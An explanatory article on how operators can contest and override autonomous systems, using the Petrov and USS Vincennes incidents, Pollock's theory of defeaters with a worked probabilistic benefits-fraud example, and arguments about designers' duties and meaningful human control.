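# How operators can contest and override autonomous systems: designing for defeaters

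## What does it mean for an operator to contest a machine's decision?

Operator contestability is the property of an autonomous system that lets the person overseeing it challenge its decisions and have the challenge take effect. The philosophers Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman set out the idea under that name in 2025. It belongs to a wider body of research on contestable AI, most of which concerns the people affected by a decision, such as loan applicants or benefits claimants. Overseers usually have the formal power to reject a machine's output, but they often cannot tell when to use it. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) illustrates this problem with two military incidents from the 1980s.

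### Two alarms

According to the US National Park Service, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet early-warning system for nuclear attack, on 26 September 1983. That day, Oko signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. The signal soon changed from "Launch" to "Missile strike", with the highest level of certainty. Petrov had perhaps 25 minutes before a missile could land. After about five minutes, he correctly decided that the alarm was probably false. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had set it off.

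Petrov doubted the warning mainly because five missiles made little sense as the start of the all-out assault he had trained for, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). He also distrusted the satellite system, which was fairly new. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual, but this can't have influenced his decision much, since the radar would not have picked up real missiles in the first few minutes. Accounts differ on what he did next. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp write that he reported a malfunction to Soviet command, but according to an account in the National Security Archive, based on what he told The Washington Post, he decided not to notify his superiors of a false report.

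On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian speedboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed 290 people. An operator had picked up a military identification signal and attributed it to the airliner, and from then on the crew treated the plane as an F-14 fighter. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the signal may well have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had set his equipment to interrogate the area around the airfield, and that setting did not follow the moving plane.

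The Vincennes had evidence against the identification the whole time. The airliner transmitted a civilian code from take-off until the missiles hit. The ship's radar recorded a steady climb to 13,500 feet while a crewman was announcing a descent. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short account by a US Navy historian, describes a sailor who checked the published flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because of the dark room, a change of time zone and the plane's 27-minute delay. The captain then asked about the contact using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet, which was descending. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the plane to be an airliner but didn't say so because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

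Buijsman and Veluwenkamp write that the altitude appeared only on screens far from where the crew tracked the flight path. But according to the official record, although the large display could not show altitude in real time, the officer advising the captain on air threats had a readout on the console directly in front of him. He didn't look at it because he trusted the colleagues who were calling out a descent. The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe doubted that one more fact would have settled the question in the time left. Only seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the plane and the decision to fire. Crowe still wanted the large display to show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

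The Vincennes is an awkward example of a machine's mistake, because Aegis, the ship's combat system, worked as designed, and its makers never advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. People and equipment together produced the false identification. This is why Buijsman and Veluwenkamp write about sociotechnical systems, in which humans, institutions and technical parts jointly produce an outcome. Somebody needed to contest the output of that whole system.

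### Objecting, explaining, appealing, stopping

An autonomous system decides or acts without a person choosing each step. The operator is the person who oversees it or works with it and may act on, change or stop its decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of human oversight requires at least one operator to actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene (EDPS, 2025). The decision subject is the person the decision is about. Contestability lets people challenge a system's decisions effectively, and *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) includes operators, decision subjects and third parties among the people who may do so. Overriding is narrower and means replacing, reversing or stopping a decision.

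A stop button lets an operator override a machine's decision but not contest it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists the two abilities as separate oversight measures. One item covers whether humans can pause, override or reverse automated decisions, and another covers whether oversight involves active review, validation or challenge of outputs. A system could satisfy the first with only a stop button. The captain of the Vincennes had the power to hold fire, but he needed a reason to use it.

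An explanation seems to supply such a reason, but often a weak one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes this precise with the example of a bank loan. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. A decision is normatively correct if it approves the loan exactly when *y* = 1. The bank can't observe *y* in advance, so it accepts some risk and sets a threshold τ. A decision is epistemically correct if it approves the loan exactly when *p(x)*, the true probability of repayment given the applicant's features *x*, exceeds τ. The bank actually computes *p̂(x̃)*, a model's estimate of that probability from the features on file. If an applicant with *p(x)* well above τ loses their job and defaults, approving the loan was epistemically correct but normatively wrong. The model may also estimate *p* inaccurately, or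 the file may be wrong about *x*.

Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's chance of approval. That looks backwards and suggests that the model errs on some cases similar to hers, but it doesn't establish that the model is wrong about her. To overturn the decision, she needs evidence about the decision itself, such as an incorrect entry in her file. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss decision subjects, but the argument doesn't depend on who receives the explanation. The reported descent of Flight 655 was in effect an incorrect feature value, and even a perfect account of how the crew weighed altitude would not have exposed it.

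An appeal comes after a decision, but an operator often has to object before the decision takes effect. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes appeal, which opposes a decision as faulty, from recourse, in which people change their own circumstances to get a different result. Both respond to an output that already exists. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) adopts from earlier work a procedure for contesting decisions afterwards, in which the person is notified of the decision, told that they may contest it, and given an explanation and a way to lodge an objection, which is then reviewed. That procedure suits a refused loan, but nobody notifies an operator that there is something to object to.

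### Why an operator may be unable to tell

Petrov could give reasons that did not come from the satellites. In 1998 the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven described the opposite condition, epistemic dependence, in which a user can explain what she did, and why, only in the system's terms. Emma Rooksby criticised that account in 2009 and compared the condition to relying on an expert, where one has good reason to believe a claim but cannot assess its truth oneself. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp keep the core of both accounts. They define a user as epistemically dependent on a system if and only if it is difficult for the user to verify its outputs independently. Such users usually trust the system, but the definition doesn't require trust, because people sometimes have to work with systems they think are flawed.

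Contesting a decision can be more or less difficult, and it can be difficult even when the operator has access to the relevant information. HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews. Recruiters can watch the recordings, but they have too little time, so they rely on the score. Experience is of limited help. An operator may learn that a system is right 95 times in 100 without learning which five cases it gets wrong. Recruiters don't learn even how often the software is right, because they never see the good candidates it wrongly rejected.

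Transparency alone does not remove this dependence. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the extreme case of an algorithm that flips a coin to decide between A and not-A. Its user can understand the process completely, so it is not opaque by Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to anyone who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Yet if the user must choose and has no other information, she is as dependent on the algorithm as before. She has learned something valuable, that the output is worthless as evidence, and a real system would be safer if its users could learn as much about it. But she still has no better answer to put in its place.

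Buijsman and Veluwenkamp count explanation methods as a form of independent checking, since these are not part of the original algorithm. They accept that explanations expose some errors but argue that they miss others. An explanation of the Vincennes's tracking equipment would not have contained the airline timetable, and making an algorithm transparent is not the same as detecting that an input is an outlier. Operators can catch such errors with outside information. However, once designers build a timetable or a second sensor into the operator's workplace, the operator depends less on the main algorithm but usually still depends on the sociotechnical system as a whole.

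### From decision subjects to operators

Research on contestable AI considered operators almost from the start. Tad Hirsch and colleagues, writing about software for mental health care in 2017, described contestability as humans challenging machine predictions, and wanted the people in control to be able to step in before a decision took effect. The emphasis then shifted to the people subject to decisions. Marco Almada argued in 2019 for "contestability by design" to protect them, saying they should be able to obtain human intervention after a decision and to dispute the choices developers make while building the system. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also gives a right to contest automated decisions to the person whose data a system processes. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) places that right at the top of the tools such a person has.

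In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) gathered this literature into a framework of five features that a contestable system should have. They drew the features from nineteen works, which they found by searching for papers published between 2016 and 2021 and following the citations. They call operators "human controllers".

| Feature | What it involves | Mainly for | Works discussing it |
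|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system may do alone, such as a second system that flags disagreements | Operators and decision subjects | 2 |
| Interactive control | Correcting or overriding a decision, or adding context to the data behind it | Operators | 5 |
| Explanations | Accounts of how a decision came about and why it counts as a good one | Decision subjects | 13 |
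| Review and intervention requests | Asking a human to reconsider a decision | Decision subjects and those acting for them | 14 |
| Tools for scrutiny | Documentation and performance records for the whole system | Decision subjects and third parties | 9 |

Six practices accompany the features: safeguards at the planning stage, development that invites stakeholders to dispute its choices, quality assurance before deployment, quality assurance after deployment, risk mitigation such as training users, and third-party oversight.

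The last column shows that nearly three times as many works discuss requests for human review as discuss the controls an operator would use. Alfrink and colleagues also repeat Almada's warning that a human at the end of the chain may be no safeguard if that person lacks the authority or the ability to draw on more information than the system supplied. Their framework does not explain further how an operator would get that information in time. It assumes that intervention is not very urgent, and they say it probably does not cover autonomous weapons or the shared control of self-driving vehicles. For those cases they refer readers to research on meaningful human control, which holds that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons and that people who understand their role should be answerable for what it does.

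Some researchers would reserve the word "contest" for decision subjects. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as the provision of information that a decision subject can use to demand that a decision be revoked, and assumes a layperson looking back at a past decision. Under that definition, an operator cannot contest anything. The restriction is reasonable in one respect, because decision subjects and operators are in different positions. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, about an algorithm meant to detect illegal holiday rentals in Amsterdam. The interviewees asked for help in understanding the decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible. They were outside the decision process, although they would have known whether they had let their homes. An operator is part of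 the process and may be able to reverse the decision immediately, but often knows nothing about the case except what is on the screen.

By 2024, research on contesting AI had begun to overlap with research on controlling it. *How to gain control and influence algorithms* (Kuilman, Siebert, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) presented contesting AI as a way to find relevant reasons. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) focus on the operator and make designers responsible for enabling contestation. They propose that designers build in defeaters, pieces of information that count against a machine's output, so that the operator has grounds to object.

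## What is a defeater, and how far should it lower trust in the machine?

The idea of a defeater comes partly from law. A contract normally exists once one party makes an offer and the other accepts it for some consideration, but fraud can void it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out such exceptions in 1949, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Roderick Chisholm later made a similar point about perception. If an object looks red to someone, she may presume that it is red, unless she learns that all the light in the room is red. John Pollock developed these observations into a theory of reasons and what defeats them, and built software that reasons in this way.

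### Rebutting and undercutting

For Pollock, a prima facie reason creates a presumption in favour of a conclusion without guaranteeing it. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls R a rebutting defeater if R is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between P and Q, by giving a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were. His standard example is an object that looks red, which is a prima facie reason to believe it is red. If a red light is shining on the object, its appearance is no longer strong evidence of its colour, because a white object would look red too. But the light is not evidence that the object is some other colour.

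An operator in a benefits office might believe a claim is fraudulent because the system flagged it. A letter from the claimant's childcare provider confirming its bills would be a rebutting defeater. A warning that the system flags such claims almost at random would be an undercutting defeater. Neither has to settle the matter. McGrath points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that defeat includes a reduction in support as well as its complete loss.

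Philosophers still argue about undercutting. McGrath accepts Scott Sturgeon's criticism of Pollock for beliefs that are not inferred, such as some perceptual beliefs, but defends roughly Pollock's account for inferred ones. That defense covers an operator who infers a conclusion from a flag. Dutant and Littlejohn's *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance* lists eight types of defeater from the literature, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp keep to Pollock's two because these already cover many design options and the existing methods for detecting a wrong output.

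### Does "data inputs" mean the same thing?

The abstract of Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's 2025 paper words the distinction differently, describing undercutting defeaters as challenges to the system's data inputs and rebutting defeaters as challenges to its conclusion. Its description of rebutting agrees with Pollock's, but its description of undercutting is harder to reconcile with his. If a claimant's file gives her income as zero when she earned €30,000, the error is in a premise, whereas Pollock's two kinds of defeater attack either the conclusion or the step that leads to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* has a separate category for this, the "reason-defeating" defeater. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, likewise treat an attack on a premise, which they call undermining, as a third kind alongside undercutting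 and rebutting.

The mismatch shrinks once we separate the machine's reasoning from the operator's. The machine computes a flag from the file, and the wrong income is a false premise in that computation. The operator infers fraud from the flag. Her premise, that the system flagged the claim, is still true, but she has lost her grounds for thinking that the system would not have flagged the claim unless it were fraudulent. So a false input undercuts the operator's inference in Pollock's sense.

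The abstract's wording is still too narrow, because many undercutters don't involve errors in the data. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp gave the example of an image classifier that reports a cat mainly because of pixels showing grass. Every pixel may be accurate, so an operator who checked only the inputs would find nothing wrong. Their older definition of an undercutter, information that a system is unreliable in a specific case, covers both the wrong income and the classifier's reliance on grass.

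### Putting numbers on a defeater

None of this says how much an operator's confidence should fall. For that, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp turn to probabilistic definitions by the philosopher Matthew Kotzen. Let H be a hypothesis, E the evidence for it and D the possible defeater. The expression *p(H | E)* means the probability of H given E. Kotzen calls rebutting defeaters "opposing", and D is one if it meets two conditions:

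*p(H | E & D) < p(H | E)* and *p(H | D) < p(H)*

In words, D lowers the probability of H when added to E, and D also lowers it when taken alone. The definition of an undercutter concerns the strength of the evidence. D is an undercutting defeater if

*d(E, H, K) > d(E, H, K & D)*

where K is background information and *d(E, H, K)* is the degree to which E supports H given K. There are several ways to measure support, and Kotzen prefers the log likelihood ratio:

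*d(E, H, K) = log [ p(E | H & K) / p(E | ¬H & K) ]*

Here, ¬H means that H is false. The ratio compares the probability of the evidence if H is true with its probability if H is false. When the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and the evidence favours neither H nor ¬H.

In a hypothetical benefits office, one claim in ten is fraudulent. The system flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones, which gives its flag a likelihood ratio of 8. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 80 fraudulent ones and 90 honest ones, so a flagged claim has a 47% chance of being fraudulent.

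Now the operator learns that the claimant is a seasonal worker, and that among seasonal workers the system flags 50% of fraudulent claims and 40% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.25, and its natural logarithm from 2.08 to 0.22. The chance of fraud drops to about 12%, close to the base rate of 10%.

Suppose instead that the claimant is not a seasonal worker but has separate tax records that support her story, and that 50% of honest claimants have such records, compared with 5% of fraudulent ones. The flag is as informative as before, but the records outweigh it, and the chance of fraud falls to about 8%.

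| Group of claims | Fraudulent | Honest | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Flagged, out of 1,000 from seasonal workers | 50 | 360 | 12% |
| Flagged, with supporting tax records | 4 | 45 | 8% |

Both results rest on assumptions about independence. The first assumes that fraud is as common among seasonal workers as among everyone else. If 30% of their claims were fraudulent, a flagged one would still have a 35% chance of being fraudulent, although the flag would add almost no evidence. If only 4% were fraudulent, the chance would fall to 5%, and learning that the claimant is a seasonal worker would both undercut the flag and count as evidence against fraud. Kotzen calls such cases hybrid.

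The second result requires that the flag and the tax records be independent once we know whether a claim is fraudulent. Among honest claimants, those with a flag must be as likely to have the records as those without one, and the same must hold among fraudulent claimants. This fails if the system has already used the records. It may have flagged the claim despite a clean tax history because everything else about the claim looked suspicious. The operator might then learn nothing new from the records, and the chance of fraud could still be 47%. An operator who counted the records a second time would arrive at 8% and pay the claim. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp see this danger in their own proposals for fraud detection, and consider it crucial to ask how far the system has already weighed the information.

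An office that doesn't know its fraud rate can't do these calculations. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention Deborah Mayo's theory of severe tests as an alternative. Under this theory, data support a hypothesis only if they fit it and the hypothesis would probably have done worse on the test if it were false. An undercutter shows that the test was too easy to pass, as when 40% of honest seasonal workers get a flag. A rebutter adds data that don't fit the hypothesis.

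Pollock himself rejected this kind of treatment. Verheij observes in *Arguments and Their Strength* that Pollock's concepts have spread widely, but his anti-probabilistic view of argument strength has attracted fewer followers. One of Pollock's examples was a fair lottery with a million tickets. If a high probability were enough for belief, one could believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one of them will win. Verheij argues that standard probability theory can handle the puzzle. An operator can also avoid it by working with the 47% probability of fraud and never rounding it to "fraudulent".

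The two approaches treat strength differently. In Modgil and Prakken's framework, a rebutting attack fails if the argument it attacks is stronger, but an undercutting attack succeeds however strong its target is. That makes sense if the undercutter removes the support altogether. But a flag with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 still carries a little information, which the probabilistic account retains.

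### What the operator should do next

The figures of 12% and 8% are close, and in an office where nine claims in ten are honest, either might be a reason to drop the case. The two kinds of defeater differ more in how far they can lower a belief. Dutant and Littlejohn define an undercutter as something that moves a belief back towards its prior probability, which is its probability before the evidence came in. A strong enough rebutter can push the belief below that prior, but an undercutter can't. If half of all claims were fraudulent, the warning about seasonal workers would leave the chance of fraud at 56%, which is hardly enough to justify either paying or refusing.

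An undercutter gives the operator reason to look again, while a rebutter also supports a different answer. If the captain of the Vincennes had learned that his identification equipment was still interrogating the airfield, he would have had reason to discount the military signal but wouldn't have known what the plane was. The airline timetable was a rebutter because it suggested that the plane was an airliner. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that a user who has only undercutters may be left with no clear right answer.

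When the evidence is tied, Pollock advises a reasoner to withhold belief and then decide separately what to do given that ignorance. He compares choosing between two equally good picnic sites with choosing between two equally likely diagnoses. Picking a picnic site at random is fine, but picking a diagnosis that way could be disastrous if both diseases are mild when left alone and the wrong treatment makes the real one much worse. The doctor should hold off on treatment, and she can see this only if she has kept track of how little she knows.

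How much a defeater matters also depends on the threshold for acting. On one view that Dutant and Littlejohn discuss, it is rational to believe something if its probability is high enough, so even weak counterevidence can be decisive when the probability was only just above the threshold. An office that investigates at 45% would investigate on a flag alone, and a defeater that lowered the probability by three percentage points would stop it.

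Trust in this output is separate from trust in the machine. The tax records clear one claimant but are little evidence about whether the next flag is wrong. The warning about seasonal workers applies to every claim they make, so an operator who takes it seriously should discount all flags on those claims and rely on the system as before elsewhere.

### When the defeater is itself defeated

Defeaters can be wrong too. Under Pollock's rules, a conclusion regains its standing if its premises hold and everything that defeated it is defeated. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes Pollock's reasoning software, gives an example in which something called Fred first looks red. The observer then learns from Merrill that she is wearing blue-tinted glasses, and later Fred looks blue. Normally that would be a reason to think Fred had changed colour. Knowing about the glasses defeats this inference,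 so the earlier conclusion that Fred is red returns.

In the benefits office, the operator might learn that the developers have since retrained the system on seasonal workers and it now performs as well on them as on anyone, which returns the chance of fraud to 47%. A defeater can also remain true but no longer give much reason for doubt. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor to a factory sees blue widgets, learns that a blue light is shining on them, and then carries one outside the beam and sees that it is blue anyway. Likewise, the system may still be poor at judging seasonal workers, but if an inspector finds that the claimant forged her invoices, the warning hardly matters.

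Misleading defeaters are more troublesome. In a case that philosophers have discussed since 1969, someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother then says that he was far away that day and that his twin brother was in the library. She is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, but a witness who hears her and doesn't know this has good reason to doubt what they saw. Similarly, an operator may reasonably act on a false or irrelevant defeater and make a harmful override, one that replaces a correct output.

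So an operator has to judge the defeater as well as the output. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for stating confidence in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or fit for use, and it treats a defeater's credibility as a matter of degree. Probabilities can do the same. Suppose that, before seeing the flag, the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the claimant is a seasonal worker, and assumes the usual rates apply if she isn't. The flag then implies a 22% chance of fraud, compared with 12% if the defeater were certain and 47% if there were none.

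### When a search finds nothing

Under Pollock's rules, refuting a defeater restores a conclusion to where it stood before. Engineers sometimes claim that it can leave confidence higher than before. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a calculation with hypothetical values in which refuting a defeater raises confidence in a safety claim above its baseline. This is reasonable if the baseline already reflected a doubt that nobody had ruled out.

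The same logic applies to single decisions. Klein proposed in 2014 that users also receive "confirmers", which indicate that the system is reliable in this case or that other sources agree with it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention the idea briefly and suggest that it may help users to know that a search for defeaters found none.

Checking for a defeater and finding none could raise the operator's confidence a great deal. Suppose that one claim in five comes from a seasonal worker, that fraud is equally common in both groups, and that the 80% and 10% are averages over all claims. Among other claimants, the system must flag 87.5% of fraudulent claims and only 2.5% of honest ones. Once the operator learns that a flagged claimant is not a seasonal worker, the chance of fraud rises from 47% to about 80%. The size of the rise depends on how good the check is, and a check that would have missed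 the problem anyway should not change her confidence.

### Evidence that nobody looked at

The Vincennes crew had a defeater available in the timetable, but they missed it when they searched. Whether unnoticed evidence can defeat a belief depends on what a defeater is. Some philosophers take defeaters to be facts, which can prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge. Others take them to be mental states, such as a belief that the light is red, which lower a belief's justification. On the second view, the timetable could not defeat the crew's belief until somebody read it correctly.

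A case by Gilbert Harman falls between the two. A friend tells you that he is spending the summer in Italy, and he is. As a trick, he has letters sent to you saying that he is in San Francisco, and they are still unopened in your pile of mail. Arguably, you don't know he is in Italy, because evidence against it is so close to hand. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp reason similarly about blame. They argue that the crew should have done more to find the conflicting information that was "readily at hand", whereas a recruiter who lacks the time to watch an interview is less clearly at fault for following a wrong score.

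On Jennifer Lackey's account, this failure would be a defect in the belief, because evidence that a person should have had counts as a normative defeater. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, deny that there are normative defeaters as she understands them. The dispute matters for deciding whom to blame afterwards, but it matters less to a designer, because evidence the operator never sees can't change the operator's decision, whichever side is right.

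### Objecting to a correct prediction

Now suppose the claimant did commit fraud, but the system flagged her partly because she holds two nationalities. The operator objects that a benefits office should not single people out for that. By Pollock's definitions, this objection does not defeat the belief that she committed fraud, because it gives no reason to think she is honest and, by itself, no reason to think the flag is unreliable.

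Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the underlying objection to bias is normative, but they count signs of bias as defeaters because biased systems are plausibly less accurate. Nationality does not usually cause fraud, so a system that relies on it has probably picked up a mere correlation. This presumption is reasonable but can fail, because a trait that doesn't cause fraud may still predict it well if it correlates with something that does. The moral objection still applies in such cases, even though the epistemic one is weaker. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the tax authority's use of dual nationality in its risk models was unlawful and discriminatory, an objection that goes beyond poor predictions.

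They also propose warning the operator when changing only the claimant's nationality would have removed the flag. They class this warning as a rebutting defeater, though it resembles an undercutter because it concerns how the system reached its result. If nationality is irrelevant to fraud, the system would have cleared the claimant on all the relevant information in the file, which is some evidence of honesty. In the invented office, only 2.4% of unflagged claims are fraudulent. If that rate also applies to the altered file, the warning does rebut the flag. But if nationality helps to predict fraud, the altered file leaves out useful information, and we can't infer that the claimant's chance of fraud is that low.

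Some moral objections can resemble undercutting defeaters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares with what Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons and with Jonathan Dancy's idea that one fact can disable another as a reason for acting. A ban on using nationality, for example, could bar the office from acting on the flag while leaving the probability of fraud unchanged. Other moral objections, such as that stopping the payment would leave a child without care, resemble rebutters because they count directly against the act.

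Some philosophers think such considerations should affect belief as well, because high stakes can make it irrational to believe something on evidence that would otherwise suffice. Dutant and Littlejohn show how to represent these "pragmatic defeaters" as raising the threshold for belief. Pollock's separation of what to believe from what to do gives a simpler description. The office can still think that fraud is 47% likely while refusing to stop a family's income on those odds.

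A moral objection to a correct prediction is thus a reason against acting on it. It is a defeater only in the wide sense, which includes anything that lowers the justification for acting on an output. The operator needs to know whether her objection is moral or about accuracy, because rechecking a claimant's invoices may settle whether the claimant committed fraud, but it won't make it fair to have selected the claimant by nationality.

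## Why might designers owe operators the power to contest?

Veluwenkamp and Buijsman argued in 2025 that designers have a duty to ensure that the people who oversee a system have the control they need to be accountable for its decisions. On their view, designers shouldn't leave operators to find their own grounds for objecting, even though defeaters take work to build.

### From accountability to a duty

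Veluwenkamp and Buijsman set two conditions for operator contestability. The operator needs access to the relevant normative reasons, and she needs the authority and mental capacity to act on them. One way to reconstruct the argument for the duty has five steps:

1. Other people hold operators accountable for the decisions of the systems they oversee.
2. It is fair to hold someone accountable for a decision only if she has control over it.
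3. An operator has that control only if she has access to the relevant normative reasons, and the authority and mental capacity to act on them.
4. Designers settle much of whether she has these things.
5. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that operators can contest.

A normative reason counts for or against an action whether or not anyone has noticed it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, contrasts normative reasons with motivating reasons, the ones a person acted on, and discusses a case by Kevin Baum and colleagues that shows how much the two can differ. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant called April because his company's hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women such as April, but it is accredited and gives no reasons for its recommendations, and Herbert justifiably believes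 it is unbiased. The bias is a normative reason against following the recommendation, but Herbert can't see it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't to blame for the discrimination, because he was in no position to know that he was discriminating.

Suppose the system had warned Herbert that it would have recommended April if she were white. He would have had a reason to look again, and it would be fair to blame him for ignoring it. But the warning would do little good if company policy required him to follow the system, or if he had two hundred applications to review by noon. Operators therefore need authority and mental capacity as well as access to reasons.

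The claim that accountability requires control is most convincing when accountability means blame. Kozlovski distinguishes accountability in this sense from answerability, which means being able to explain or justify a decision, and from attributability, which means that the decision reflects the person's own values. He thinks Herbert lacks all three. Still, some obligations don't depend on control. A building's owner, for example, may have to pay for damage she could not have prevented. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, point out that technology has increased our control over nature and society but also created risks we can hardly control. If all responsibility required control, nobody would have to deal with those risks.

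People seem to connect choice with responsibility when they judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This is evidence about how operators feel, but it doesn't settle when blame is fair.

The last step is the weakest, because being able to help someone doesn't always oblige you to do it. A principle of fairness would supply the obligation: anyone who helps put a person in a job where others will hold her accountable owes her the means to do that job. Even then, Herbert's company could remove the obligation by announcing that he merely passes on the system's decisions and is no longer accountable for them. That would be fairer to Herbert, but April would have nobody to hold to account.

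### Gaps in responsibility and gaps in control

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm and no one can be held responsible for it. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that we must either stop holding people responsible for what learning systems do or stop using those systems. Robert Sparrow raised a similar problem for autonomous weapons in 2007. The machine isn't the sort of thing we can blame, and the people around it can't control or predict it well enough to deserve blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* explains that, on this view, no one is responsible if a self-driving car hits someone. Some philosophers would hold military commanders responsible for autonomous weapons, but Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that other uses of AI have nobody in a comparable role.

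Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that blame for the others is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is that a machine may pose more risk than is morally acceptable, and they call this a control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define it as a mismatch between an agent's actual causal control and the moral control that it ought to have or at least imitate. A self-driving car has causal control because it steers and brakes. If it doesn't slow down near a school when a decent driver would, it has a control gap.

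The claim that no responsibility gaps exist fits a little awkwardly with the argument from accountability, although Veluwenkamp co-wrote the work behind both. If the claim is right, designers can't owe operators defeaters in order to fill such a gap. But the earlier work suggests a separate argument for the duty, which is that designers must keep risk at an acceptable level, and having an operator who can catch errors is one way to do that. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also propose a second-order "duty of moral control", which would help to explain why anyone has to close the gap.

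The two arguments can give different answers. Suppose a system is so reliable that its remaining risk is acceptable, and its operator can't contest it but takes the blame for its rare failures. There is no control gap, yet this is unfair to her. In a case where nobody would ever blame the operator, fairness to her gives designers no reason to build in defeaters, but the safety of the people affected might. The duty looks strongest where both arguments apply, as they do in hiring.

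Veluwenkamp has since concluded that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) replaces it with two narrower concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

### What kind of control?

In this debate, a person can have control over a system without operating it directly. The idea of meaningful human control came from political discussions of autonomous weapons in the 2010s, when campaigners and governments wanted more than a human who was nominally in charge. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the idea into a philosophical theory by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. In that account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she could recognise and respond to reasons, and if the process that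 led to her decision was her own.

The theory has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Kozlovski's example is a passenger who wants to get home in time for a football match. A self-driving car should consider that wish, but it should also consider the passenger's wish to arrive alive and the other people using the road. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand what the system can do and appreciate her moral responsibility for its behaviour.

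"System" here means the whole sociotechnical system, so a hiring process can track the relevant reasons even if its algorithm doesn't detect its own bias, as long as Herbert notices the bias and can act on it. Defeaters therefore let the whole system respond to reasons that the machine misses.

The tracing condition rules out choosing somebody to blame after the fact. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car with a test driver on board hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Kozlovski points out that arbitrarily naming the driver as responsible would not have satisfied the condition. The driver would have needed suitable training and a system that made it technically feasible to act on that responsibility.

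Neither condition guarantees that an operator can contest a system's decisions. The person who satisfies tracing need not be an operator. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes how vehicle designers, regulators and society also exert control over automated driving, but from further away. The theory is also deliberately vague about how much someone has to understand. An operator might know how reliable a system is overall and accept responsibility for using it, yet be unable to tell when it is wrong. To contest a decision, she needs information about that particular case.

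### Two conditions or four?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival list of four conditions that an overseer must meet for oversight to be effective. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. The table compares these four conditions with the two for operator contestability.

| Condition in Sterz and colleagues | What the operator needs | Closest match in Veluwenkamp and Buijsman |
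|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real way to change the system or its effects | Authority, in part |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including what each intervention would do | Access to normative reasons |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and carry it out | Mental capacity, in part |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risk while giving other interests their due | None |

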